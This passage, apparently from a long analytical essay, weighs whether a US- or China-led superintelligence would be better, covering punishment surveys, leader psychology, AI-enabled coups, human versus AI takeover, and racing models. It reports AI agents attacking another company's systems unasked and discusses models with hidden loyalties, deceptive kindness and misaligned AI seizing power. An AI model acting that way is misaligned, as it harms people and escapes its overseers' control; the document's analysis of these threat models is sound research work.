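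Wei Dai doubts that Western government would survive superintelligence, no matter where the superintelligence was built. He worries that groups within Western societies could break away and set up colonies with vast computing power and whatever laws they liked. OscarD values variety because it produces new ideas, but Dai has in mind groups that have already settled on terrible ideas and would no longer have neighbours able to restrain them.

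### Who wants a hell?

OscarD prefers the West partly because his favourite moral views are more common there. Dai's other objection is that the views OscarD would most detest are also more common there, such as the belief that certain acts, or even thoughts, deserve eternal punishment by God, and that some of those colonies might act on them. Dai says he is torn and may slightly prefer a CCP-dominated future, despite his family's past experience of the party. He thinks both options are extremely risky.

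A survey in the essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026), published a few months later, gives some evidence on this. In the essay, David Althaus, Clare Harris and colleagues worry about what dogmatic, hate-filled movements that will use any amount of violence might do with advanced AI. They surveyed 3,082 adults online in the United States, Britain, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and kept the answers of 1,084.

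To stay in the sample, people had to pass two attention checks, say they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. The researchers also asked what share of humanity deserves an extremely happy life and, a few questions later, what share deserves unbearable pain forever. They dropped anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110%.

One statement was that if hell did not exist, people should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering forever. Two similar statements were about building "a system" that would cause deserving people endless unbearable pain. Many people might agree just to express anger at evil. Althaus and colleagues therefore counted someone as a consistent supporter only if they also chose "forever" when asked how long the worst people should suffer, and said that at least 1% of humanity deserves unbearable pain without end.

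| Statement | US, Britain and Pakistan | China, Turkey and Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| People should create hell if it doesn't exist | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

In a reply to Dai under OscarD's essay, Althaus reported that about 16–19% of Chinese respondents and 10–14% of American ones consistently supported eternal punishment across the statements, although most of the Chinese respondents were atheists or agnostics. He said that if the results hold up, concern about eternal punishment counts against a Chinese-led future.

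Dai found the data hard to believe because the supplementary tables seemed to show that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58% of humanity deserved eternal unbearable pain. Althaus explained that this figure included people who had failed the quality checks. Among those who passed, a quarter of Chinese respondents put the share at 10% or more. Dai replied that if so many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, those who passed were probably also less careful than the Americans. He suggested using how long each person spent on each question to estimate who had been careless.

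Harris answered that they had not recorded those times, and that other ways of modelling carelessness needed assumptions she did not accept. She added that someone clicking at random would be very unlikely to count as a consistent supporter, and that removing all the attention checks barely changed the share of supporters.

A rough calculation supports her about random clicking. Someone answering at random would agree with the statement about hell three times in seven, choose "forever", the last of 11 options, one time in 11, and nearly always put the share of humanity above 1%. They would give all three answers about 4% of the time, so random clicking would lower the Chinese figure. People who agreed with everything and chose the far end of each scale would raise it. The check on the two shares should have removed the worst cases, because someone who answered 100% to both would have a total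 of 200%.

The comparison between China and the United States is still weak. If the six countries had contributed equally to the final sample, each would have about 180 people, and the gap of about five percentage points between the two would have a margin of error of about seven points.

The samples do not represent either country well. Of the Americans recruited through the website Prolific, 39% were atheists or agnostics, compared with 14% of those recruited through another site, Positly. The Positly figure is much closer to the national average. The Chinese respondents were also recruited through Positly. If religious Americans are more likely to want a hell, an American sample with too few of them would make the United States look better than it is.

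The survey is therefore poor evidence that Chinese people are more vengeful than Americans, but it weakens Dai's argument that the West is the greater danger because more people there believe in hell. In both countries, a noticeable minority seems willing to endorse endless torture, and many of them don't need religion to do so.

### From the public to the people in charge

Leaders would set either government's policy on hell, and their views may differ from those of the average citizen. The CCP's leaders rose through a party of more than 100 million members, and Althaus and colleagues guess that only 5–25% of those members truly believe in its official ideology. They cite a finding that 40% believe in feng shui, which the party has spent decades trying to stamp out as superstition. If official doctrine is a poor guide to party members' views, a survey of the general public is probably no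 better a guide to the Politburo's.

American voters have more say over who governs them, but a majority could outvote the 10–14% who want a hell, so that minority might have little effect on national law. Their wishes would matter more in Dai's world of separate colonies. If the United States gave every citizen an equal share of the stars and let owners do as they pleased with them, people who wanted a hell would own more than a tenth of the American share, and the result would be appalling even if few of them acted on the wish. An American-led future would therefore need enforceable limits on what owners could do, and liberals who dislike interfering with distant communities may be slow to set them.

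People who tick a box in a survey might never order anyone's torture. Althaus and colleagues warn against treating the answers as real commitments, and think some respondents only meant that they disapproved of evil people. But they point out that a powerful AI could make carrying out a wish as quick and abstract as answering a survey. OscarD suggests having an AI interview the most punitive respondents and gently present more merciful views, to find out how firmly they hold their own. Such interviews might be a better guide to a future ruler than another survey percentage, since a ruler with a superintelligence could hear every argument for mercy if he wanted to.

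### What the contenders say they want

China's government has aimed since 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, reports that Chinese regulations require advanced AI to "uphold core socialist values". He takes this to mean following the Communist Party's account of history and morality, and describes the government's priorities as social stability, party authority and collective harmony.

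Xi has also campaigned for what he calls common prosperity, meaning less inequality. Joseph_Chu argues that a party still communist in name might share the benefits of AI more equally than American companies would. But participants in the LessWrong discussion note that Xi opposes what he calls "welfarism", bans entertainment he considers decadent, and tells young people to "eat bitterness", or endure hardship. In economic downturns he has preferred investing in industry and national strength to giving consumers money. It is hard to tell whether he would see a life of ease for everyone as the goal of communism or as a form of decay.

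The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative American research group, thinks Washington lacks a positive idea of what American AI is for. Many officials assume that if the United States gets far enough ahead, its values will spread by themselves, so they see little need to say which values they mean. He would like a presidential council or a congressional commission to work this out. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, a journal article on the global competition, claims more broadly that neither governments nor companies have a clear vision of what winning would look like.

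American policy is more definite on space. If officials extended the permissive approach of the Artemis Accords to other stars, the first companies to arrive could own most of what they reached.

The companies' leaders have described more of the future they want. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. One participant in the LessWrong discussion calls the politics of some American AI leaders "pretty awesome". Sam Altman of OpenAI supports a universal basic income and Georgism, the view that people should share the value of land because nobody made it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes AI will cure most diseases, help poor countries grow and make peace easier to keep. The participant also praises Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The participant admits that this might all be posturing, but thinks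 the ideas are too detailed to be only that.

Elon Musk is the contender whose ambitions most obviously extend beyond Earth. He founded SpaceX and xAI, and has long wanted people to settle Mars so that humanity could survive a catastrophe on Earth. But someone who only wanted a refuge would be content with a few well-separated colonies.

Even if we take these people at their word, their aims leave the largest decisions open. Two companies could both sincerely want to benefit humanity, but one might count digital minds as part of humanity while the other treated them as equipment. Curing every disease on Earth would not determine who may settle another galaxy. Altman's Georgism could have large consequences if he applied it to stars. Nobody made the stars, just as nobody made land, so everyone would have a claim to part of their value. A hegemon in Washington or Beijing could take either side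 of each question without breaking any of the promises described here.

A leader's stated values may also have little effect on how people use a technology. Drexel gives the example of the internet, which its American designers wanted to be open and hard for anyone to control. China's government turned it into a tool of censorship and surveillance, with help from American companies. AI is different if the first builder becomes a hegemon, because nobody else could repurpose what it had made. But a later American government could still repurpose the systems today's idealists are building.

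### Judging by conduct

People who distrust stated visions can look at how each government behaves now. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, describes its writer's shift from a strong feeling that China must not win to being "much more ambivalent". The post argues that the White House already uses AI for hacking, for wars the writer considers illegal and to strengthen its military, so it can't claim to be a much more responsible user than Beijing. The writer also judges how a country would share future abundance by how it shares its wealth now, and finds the American record discouraging. As a citizen of an American ally, the writer still slightly prefers the United States, but can see why much of the world would not.

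How each government treats those who cannot vote or resist may be a better guide to the total value of the future than how it shares its wealth. Wealth sharing matters mainly to people alive at the time, while nearly everyone affected by a hegemon's decisions about space could be unable to vote or resist.

The American record abroad is worse than its record at home. In the Effective Altruism Forum comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a Chinese-Indonesian sociologist points out that the United States encouraged the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people, and supplied intelligence to the killers. A co-author replies that such crimes broke liberal principles and had to be hidden from Congress and the public, and that Americans can now read the documents and condemn what happened. Another commenter warns that communists defend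 communism in the same way, by saying that its worst leaders betrayed it.

It matters whether a government has to hide its crimes from voters. Althaus and colleagues attribute less than 3% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies and 60% to totalitarian regimes, though these shares depend on who is blamed when a democracy helps another government kill. But exposure came far too late for the Indonesians, who could not vote in American elections. Digital minds in a distant galaxy would depend on voters caring about them in time, and there might never be a reporter there to expose their mistreatment.

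Another difference is that the United States naturalises hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, while China naturalises hardly anyone. A government used to granting foreigners citizenship may find it easier to imagine a new kind of mind as a citizen. This is only a slight reason for hope about an American-led future, because Americans are divided about immigration.

China's foreign ambitions might make it easier to bargain with. Althaus and colleagues suggest that these ambitions could be satisfied, because they focus on places that China claims on historical grounds. Such claims don't extend to other galaxies, so a Chinese government that cared mainly about its own region and security might give up most of the distant stars in exchange for guarantees of both. But its ambitions might grow if it acquired the means to settle everything within reach.

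The evidence gives a modest reason to expect better conduct from the United States, mainly because its institutions still allow people to argue with their rulers and replace them. The evidence about national values is much weaker, consisting largely of impressions, small differences between surveys and the opinions of people who may not be in power when the decision comes. Since neither side has committed to a position on digital minds or the ownership of galaxies, who is in charge at the time could easily matter more than which country they come from.

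Even the modest American advantage could disappear for someone most concerned about the worst outcomes. Elias Au-Yeung, who also commented on OscarD's essay, thinks both very good and very bad results would be more likely in an American-led future. In the earlier example, the American-led future had a 16% chance of being mostly great and the Chinese-led one 11%. Suppose the American-led future also has a 1.5% chance of containing something like a vast artificial hell and the Chinese-led one 0.5%, and that every other outcome is worth about nothing. The American-led future is then better only if such a hell would be less than five times as bad as a mostly great future would be good.

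## Does it matter more how power is held than which side wins?

Whether Washington or Beijing controls a superintelligence may matter less than how many people share that control, what those people are like, and how they decide what to value.

With the invented numbers used earlier to compare the two countries, how power is held matters about as much as which side wins. Allowing for the possibility that either country changes its system, an American lead raised the chance of a mostly great future by only 5 percentage points. Ensuring that the United States stayed a democracy would add 4 points, and raising China's chance of becoming a democracy from 10% to 60% would eliminate the advantage of an American lead.

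Korea comes closest to a test, because one nation has been split between two governments since the 1940s. In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Althaus and colleagues call it almost a natural experiment, though they allow for other causes. Nearly half of North Korea's 26 million people are malnourished, while South Koreans are more than 20 times as rich as North Koreans. But military rulers ran South Korea for much of that time, so the contrast may have more to do with what the rulers wanted than with how many people held power.

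Owen Cotton-Barratt took a version of this view when he asked OscarD how leaders with concentrated power would work out what to do. He thinks it especially matters whether they want to become wiser.

One ruler might think digital minds are mere equipment, but want to know if he is wrong and listen to advisers who disagree with him. Another might treat digital minds kindly because his party's founder said to, and forbid anyone to reopen the subject. Digital minds would be better off under the second ruler next year, but perhaps better off under the first in a thousand years. The thousand-year prediction assumes that reflection tends to improve people's values, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it would do so reliably.

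OscarD's main reason for preferring an American lead is that it is more likely to produce better moral ideas. On this reasoning, which country leads is largely evidence of how the people in charge will think, so it would be less useful to someone who knew more about those people.

### How a few people could take over a democracy

An American lead might not leave American voters in control. Coup plotters have always needed help from soldiers and officials, who might refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove this protection by letting a leader replace soldiers and officials with machines that obey only him.

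Machines could make a plot much easier to staff, as an example with invented numbers shows. If a plot needs 50 officers, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or informing on the others, it has about an 8% chance of getting all of them to cooperate. If machines do most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to 77%.

The machines might also have secret loyalties. Someone with enough access to a model's training could make it work normally for an army or a government until they ordered it to serve them instead. If AI systems helped to build their successors, they might pass the loyalty on, and the people who relied on them might never find out.

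Exclusive access to the most advanced AI systems is another danger. The few people able to use them at full strength could have better military plans and hacking tools than everyone who was supposed to restrain them. The head of an AI company might be in this position before the public knew such a system existed.

Nobody has carried out a coup like this, so the argument rests on how one could work. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* adds that the plotters might not end up in power. They would have to trust their AI to seize the country, with few people available to control it, and a misaligned AI could keep power for itself.

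Power could also end up in fewer hands without anyone plotting to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that as AI replaces human labour and thinking, it can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state, including their influence as voters and consumers. Elections might continue but have less and less effect on how a country is run.

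Having many decision-makers doesn't guarantee a variety of values either, because a country could have billions of them who hardly disagree. In the comments on OscarD's essay, Wei Dai expects many AI agents to do the thinking in a future economy, with each one either copying a central AGI or sharing its goals, because agents with the same goals waste less effort on conflicting incentives.

### What kind of person ends up in charge?

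The people who seize power are unlikely to be a random sample of the population. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, worry about people with strong "dark" traits. Machiavellian people manipulate others for their own ends, narcissists overestimate their own importance, psychopaths lack empathy and guilt, and sadists enjoy other people's pain. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed and, according to Albert Speer, watched the film again and again.

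Such traits often come with an obsession with power, and may help people get it. With an aligned AGI and a way to avoid death, a sadist could rule forever, with nobody left to restrain him.

Dictators rarely volunteer for psychological tests, so *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), by the political scientists Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros, used scholars' ratings instead. More than 1,800 scholars rated 157 leaders who had stood in elections between 2016 and 2019. Nai and Toros compared 14 leaders whom observers often call autocratic, including Putin, Trump, Erdoğan and Modi, with the other 143.

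| Trait, rated from 0 to 4 | Autocrats | Other right-wing leaders | All other leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The differences are fairly large, but the measurements are crude. On average only about six scholars rated each leader, using two short statements for each trait, and they already knew how the leaders had behaved. Anyone who has heard a president defend extrajudicial killings will probably rate him as callous, so the ratings may partly reflect the same behaviour that made him look like an autocrat. All 14 had competed in elections, which excludes the rulers of China and North Korea. High scores also don't identify a tyrant, since Emmanuel Macron was among those who scored above 3.5 for narcissism.

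Althaus and Baumann mention a similar problem with the historical evidence. Historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good. Political instability or extreme ideology might also explain the atrocities better than personality does. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders worsen broader risks, such as great-power war, and call the evidence for this fairly weak.

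Ordinary citizens may also differ from country to country. In *Citizens in democratic countries have more benevolent traits, fewer malevolent traits*, a psychologist discusses a study he worked on, in which people in more democratic countries reported more kindness and empathy and fewer dark traits. The participants described themselves through a website, and people who did so may not be typical of their countries. Democracy might make people kinder, but the link could also arise because kinder people are better at keeping a democracy.

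A ruler can inflict cruelty on a vast scale without enjoying it. Althaus and colleagues describe ideological fanatics as people who are absolutely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and will use any amount of violence, and they think the most dangerous fanatics have all three characteristics. An imaginary "Bayesian Nazi", who held Nazi beliefs without being certain of them, could still change his mind. Martin Luther King also had strong moral convictions, but he was open to evidence and rejected violence.

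By their count, fanatics were responsible for 69% of deaths from mass violence since 1800, and fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities. They say they are not historians and that many of their classifications are debatable. The ten worst atrocities account for 68% of the deaths in their list of large events, so reclassifying two or three of them could change the percentages a lot. But it would take much more reclassification to make fanaticism look unimportant.

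A fanatic's certainty may do more damage in the long run than his hatred, because he sees no reason to reflect on his values and might keep them even if he did. Althaus and colleagues add that fanatics can have "fussy" preferences, meaning that they object to almost every possible use of matter, including most kinds of flourishing life. One of them argues in a comment on the essay that when one side is far stronger than the other, the result is a Pax Americana if that side holds liberal democratic norms and genocide if its ideology is fanatical. On this view, the values of whoever holds power matter most. The massacres in Indonesia fit this argument poorly, because a liberal democracy encouraged them.

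### A human takeover or an AI takeover?

Some people might accept a president or chief executive with enormous power if that made an AI takeover less likely. Whether that is sensible depends on how bad each outcome would be. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse, though he calls the piece a rough research note.

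He expects the average advanced AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does. Developers try to reward AI only for being honest, helpful and kind, and they can monitor it far more closely than anyone monitors a child.

Davidson himself points out several weaknesses in this argument. Developers can reward an AI only for appearing kind, and a superhuman AI might get better at appearing kind without being kind. Future systems may also do most of their learning on automated tasks such as programming, where they are rewarded for finishing the job. An AI with drives shaped by this training might take over and use the stars for something people would find almost worthless.

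An AI that seized power would also probably be worse than the average AI, because its training would have gone badly wrong. Suppose everyone's values are scored, with higher scores being better. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 2. If only those scoring below −1 seize power, about one in six of each group would do it. The people who did would average about −1.5 and the AIs about −2.1, so the AIs in power would have worse values than the people in power, even though AIs have better values on average.

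Davidson thinks this exaggerates the danger from AI, because an agent's willingness to seize power depends less on whether its goals are bad than on whether it respects laws, property and other people's control. Developers might fail to make an AI obedient and still succeed in making it care about human welfare. If willingness to seize power had no connection to bad goals, the AIs that seized power would still average 1 in the example, and the people who did so would average 0. Davidson expects some connection, so the truth would be somewhere in between.

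People who seize power have probably gone through a harsh selection of their own, and Davidson expects many of them to have dark traits. He thinks they are more likely than an AI to torture for pleasure or revenge. An AI with strange goals might waste the galaxies, but it would have no particular reason to cause suffering. Davidson also thinks humans are more likely to make terrible mistakes, for instance when dealing with threats, although a ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid these. However, Alexander argues that a secure and very rich ruler has less reason to hurt people.

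A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, however, had spent time at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies extreme suffering, and wrote that the question used to come up there often. The commenter recalled that several people had considered it and decided that a human takeover was probably better in expectation than an AI takeover.

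It is hard to say who is right. History has many human tyrants to learn from, but what we know about the values of AI comes from systems much weaker than one that could conquer the world. If alignment failed completely, the kindness of earlier chatbots would be weak evidence of how such a system would behave. Still, human tyrants have been bad enough that keeping a person in charge is not much of a safeguard by itself.

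### Could one wise ruler do better than everyone together?

Some autocrats have ruled fairly well. Althaus and Baumann mention Marcus Aurelius, Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew, Juan Carlos of Spain and Gorbachev. A ruler like these, with superintelligent advice, could protect digital minds long before most voters thought they needed protecting, and a divided public might never protect them at all.

Whether sharing power helps depends on how people share it. Suppose only one person in 100 would use the stars well. If everyone gets an equal share, 1% of the stars are used well. If a lottery gives all the stars to one person, they have a 1% chance of all being used well. Someone with linear values, who thinks twice as many well-used stars are twice as good, should find the equal split and the lottery equally good, apart from the gains from trade that a sole ruler forgoes. But if everyone votes on a single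 policy for all the stars, the majority wins and none are used well. So if most people are wrong, even a ruler chosen at random might be better than a referendum.

Voting works much better when most people are right. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that majority voting can greatly amplify voters' tendency to be right or wrong. If 101 voters each have an independent 60% chance of choosing the better policy, the majority chooses it about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each voter's chance is 40%.

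Factory farming suggests that the public could be more likely to be wrong than right on some questions. Althaus and colleagues call it arguably the largest moral catastrophe of our time, but they leave it out of their count of atrocities for practical and methodological reasons. Their finding that democracies caused less than 3% of deaths from mass violence therefore shows little about how democracies treat beings who can't vote, and these might be most of the beings in a settled universe.

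Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum version of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* raise similar worries about liberal societies. One thinks nineteenth-century officials in the British Empire used classical liberal ideas to justify doing nothing about major famines. The Chinese-Indonesian sociologist argues that danger can come from a way of thinking so widely accepted that people mistake it for neutral reason. A shared error can therefore last even if nobody is a fanatic.

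One of the essay's authors replies that liberal democracy does not guarantee safety, but it produces better outcomes on average, fails catastrophically less often, and has ways to notice and correct its failures. This is a good answer as long as mistakes can still be corrected. If a mistaken majority locked in its views soon after building a superintelligence, critics would have no time to persuade anyone.

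A wise ruler would be hard to find. Nobody is proposing to choose one at random, and the people who most want to rule are often the wrong people. Althaus and Baumann warn that the most dangerous candidates have enough self-control to hide what they are like, and that many dictators successfully presented themselves as selfless visionaries. Most current tests for dark traits are interviews or questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass.

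Their list of better autocrats is not entirely encouraging either. People admire Juan Carlos and Gorbachev largely because they loosened their hold on power. Marcus Aurelius left his empire to his son Commodus, who ruled disastrously. An immortal Marcus would have avoided that problem, but he might also have kept slavery in Rome to this day.

Enterthewoods, another commenter on OscarD's essay, has more faith in people. In dictator games, experiments where one person decides how to split some money and the other has to accept it, the first person often gives some away. The sums are small, and Enterthewoods doesn't know what people would do with very large ones, but suspects that almost anyone with so much to spare would give a little to make the world a good place. Still, the commenter calls relying on a ruler's kindness "more of a hope than a solution".

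### Teaching AI to refuse

If AI can replace the soldiers who might have refused, developers could try to teach it to refuse as well. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models, and the company uses it to train them. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes a passage from the constitution telling Claude not to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The passage compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI 'constitution'* (2026) reports that Claude must also never "kill or disempower" humanity, and that earlier versions of the constitution were softer guidelines.

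A rule like this might stop an executive who simply asked the company's AI to help with a coup. It would do less against someone who could secretly retrain the AI, or who had another AI without the rule. Whoever controls the training can also change the rule openly. Zvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is much too early to make the constitution hard to amend, because it is at best a second draft on extremely difficult questions. He is probably right, but keeping it easy to amend makes the rule weak protection against the people who can change it.

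An AI would also have to decide which concentrations of power are illegitimate. A military coup is easy to judge, but it is harder to judge an elected president who persuades a frightened legislature to grant him emergency powers and then keeps renewing them. If the AI refuses to help him, it is overruling an elected government on its own judgement, but if it helps, it may be enabling him to seize power, as obedient soldiers did in earlier coups.

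## Are the differences large enough to justify a race?

Someone who would rather have the United States control a superintelligence than China still has to decide how much danger to accept to achieve that. A country that hurries has less time to make sure its AI does what the country intends, and if the AI escapes control, neither country's values shape the future.

### The case for getting there first

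The best-known case for racing is "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI. He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when American-led forces were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq technologically. They won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost over 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power, because swarms of tiny drones could find and sabotage its weapons.

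A dictator with such an advantage could also lock in his rule. Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because "I don't know what the right values are". He trusts free societies to experiment and correct their mistakes. OscarD prefers an American lead for a similar reason.

He argues that a large lead would make the world safer too. A country two years ahead could stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to check its systems, but one two months ahead would have no time to spare. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" while the race is close, since a country that cheated for a few months might win outright. He wants the United States to pull so far ahead that China knows it has lost, and then offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits if it accepts rules on safety and dangerous weapons.

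This plan is weakest before China gives up. Aschenbrenner himself expects tremendous incentives for first strikes, and they would be strongest for a government that thought it was about to lose permanently. And the surer the United States became of winning, the less reason it would have to offer good terms, as Moorhouse's numbers for early deals showed.

Other critics doubt that a lead in AI would bring such dominance. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why, if AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, we should assume that the United States would still control it. Vastly better technology doesn't always win wars, as the American withdrawal from Afghanistan showed, though Aschenbrenner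 could answer that no army has yet had a superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner's case also mostly concerns a shorter period than the one at issue here. In an interview that Dubach (2026) quotes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Aschenbrenner says the stakes include the world order "for the next century". His argument extends to the distant future only if lock-in also occurs.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has moved further from racing. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast coming changes*. The blogger thezvi read that essay as a commitment to keep racing in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By September, Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

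Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, though nobody had asked them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

Amodei still wants to win. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes him as wanting to "keep democracies’ AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that they have room to slow down. He and Aschenbrenner both value a lead partly for the extra time it gives, but Amodei wants to start using that time now.

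### Alexander's dilemma

Scott Alexander reaches a very different conclusion in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023). He argues that abundance would make any decent controller acceptable, so changing who is in control isn't important enough to "trade off against the chance we survive at all".

Alexander also doubts that there is a race worth winning. Edison may have won the race for electricity, but his descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. If AI is like that, whoever comes second can catch up. Coming first would matter far more if AI improved itself so quickly that China could turn a six-month lead into starships overnight. But its engineers would then have had no chance to test the intermediate versions, so he expects that they would lose control of the AI, and the winner probably wouldn't survive.

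This leaves out the speeds in between. If AI made decades of progress in a year or two, engineers might have time to test each new version, and a lead of a few months might still grow into hegemony. MacAskill expects even a small lead to become decisive when growth keeps accelerating. The case for racing depends on progress falling within this middle range, and nobody knows how wide the range is.

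By late 2025 Alexander sounded more supportive of the race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts the idea of a race for the sake of argument, but also says that people worried about AI safety "actually want to win the race with China", because they don't want dictators to have superintelligence. The two essays are compatible if safety measures reduce America's lead very little, as the later one argues.

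### A worked example

Suppose side A would use a superintelligence better than side B would. A future led by A is worth 1, a future led by B is worth *v*, and a future in which people lose control of the AI is worth 0. If A is cautious, there is an 80% chance that people keep control and, if they do, a 60% chance that A leads. If A races, the chance of keeping control falls to 75%, but A's chance of leading if people keep control rises to 80%. These numbers are invented.

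Caution is worth 0.80 × (0.60 + 0.40*v*) and racing is worth 0.75 × (0.80 + 0.20*v*), where *v* is the value of B's future as a fraction of A's. The two are equal when *v* is about 0.71, so A should race only if B's future would be worth less than about 71% of A's.

| Value of B's future (*v*) | Caution | Racing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 0.768 | 0.735 |
| 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.675 |
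| 0 | 0.480 | 0.600 |

On the gamble measure, someone who values B's future at 0.9 should accept up to a 10% risk of extinction to swap it for A's. But here the same person should refuse to give up five percentage points of safety, because racing doesn't guarantee the swap. It makes A's leadership only 20 points more likely, so the expected gain is 0.75 × 0.20 × 0.1, or 0.015. The expected loss is 0.048, because racing also lowers the chance of any good future by five points.

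The invented figures used earlier for the two countries fall almost exactly on the dividing line. An American-led future had a 16% chance of being mostly great and a Chinese-led one 11%, with all other outcomes worth about nothing. That makes *v* about 0.69, and racing comes out slightly ahead, at 0.703 to 0.700. The initial chances, which did not account for either country changing its political system, were 20% and 10%. Those make *v* 0.5 and racing clearly better.

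Changing the other inputs moves the dividing line a long way.

| Change to the example | Race only if *v* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| Racing costs 2 points of safety, not 5 | 0.88 |
| Racing costs 10 points of safety | 0.44 |
| Racing costs 20 points of safety | 0 |
| Caution leaves A a 40% chance of leading, not 60% | 0.85 |
| Caution leaves A a 70% chance of leading | 0.44 |
| Caution leaves A a 75% chance of leading | 0 |

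A threshold of 0 means racing is better only if B's future would be worse than extinction. People who agree completely about China can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on what engineers or export controls will achieve.

Only the average estimate of *v* matters in this model. Someone who thinks B's future has an 80% chance of being worth 0.95 and a 20% chance of being worth nothing should use 0.76, and choose caution. But someone who gives it a 90% chance of being worth 0.95 and a 10% chance of being worth −2, perhaps because it might contain a vast hell, should use about 0.66, and race. That person would also have to ask how likely A is to create a hell. Anyone who isn't sure that A is the better side must also include cases where *v* is above 1, which favour caution.

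### How little we know about the inputs

Nobody has measured the chance of keeping control of a superintelligence, or how much a race would reduce it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, objects to treating the danger as a throw of "grim cosmic dice", because its size depends on how developers train and test their systems. If extra time let them raise the chance of control without a race from 80% to 90%, while the chance with a race stayed at 75%, A should race only if *v* were below about 0.29. However, thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes companies can build AI safely. If the problem is too hard to solve in the extra time, caution does little to improve the chance of control.

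The effect of caution on the lead is easier to estimate, at least for modest safety rules. In the 2025 essay, Alexander puts the American advantage in computing power at about ten to one, which he equates to a lead of one or two years. He estimates that the safety laws then under discussion would add about 1% to the cost of training a model, and that the next round might add another 1%. Together they would reduce the advantage to about 9.8 to one. If a lead grows with the logarithm of computing power, this would shorten it by three to six days. By comparison, allowing unrestricted chip sales to China could cut the advantage to about two to one.

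If these figures are roughly right, a country could adopt many such rules without noticeably changing who leads. The figures don't measure the effect of stopping work for a year, which many people would consider the real alternative to racing.

The example also assumes that people are equally likely to keep control of the AI whichever side leads. Aschenbrenner worries that China would take less care. But some people argued in 2026 that China might be *more* likely to stop a rogue AI, because the Communist Party fears anything that could threaten its hold on power and might see advanced AI as such a threat. They point out that Chinese officials are already closely involved in AI development, that Beijing has turned down advanced American chips in order to build up its own industry, and that it has publicised court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI.

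This could reverse the conclusion. If people had an 85% chance of keeping control under a Chinese lead and a 75% chance under an American one, a Chinese lead would be better for anyone who put *v* above about 0.88.

There is little evidence for those percentages, though. Officials in authoritarian countries often hide bad news from their superiors, as they did at Chernobyl, and a Chinese engineer who warned the public might go to prison. Chinese companies also seem to put less effort into safety than American ones. The Chinese Communist Party might decide that AI is the best tool it has had for enforcing loyalty, and want more of it. And if an AI were capable enough, officials could not stop it however closely they watched it.

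China's restraint may have a simpler explanation. Alexander thinks most Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, and plan to stay a year or two behind while putting AI into factories and drones. Leaders who don't believe in superintelligence have no special reason to be careful with it, and they might start racing once they came to believe in it.

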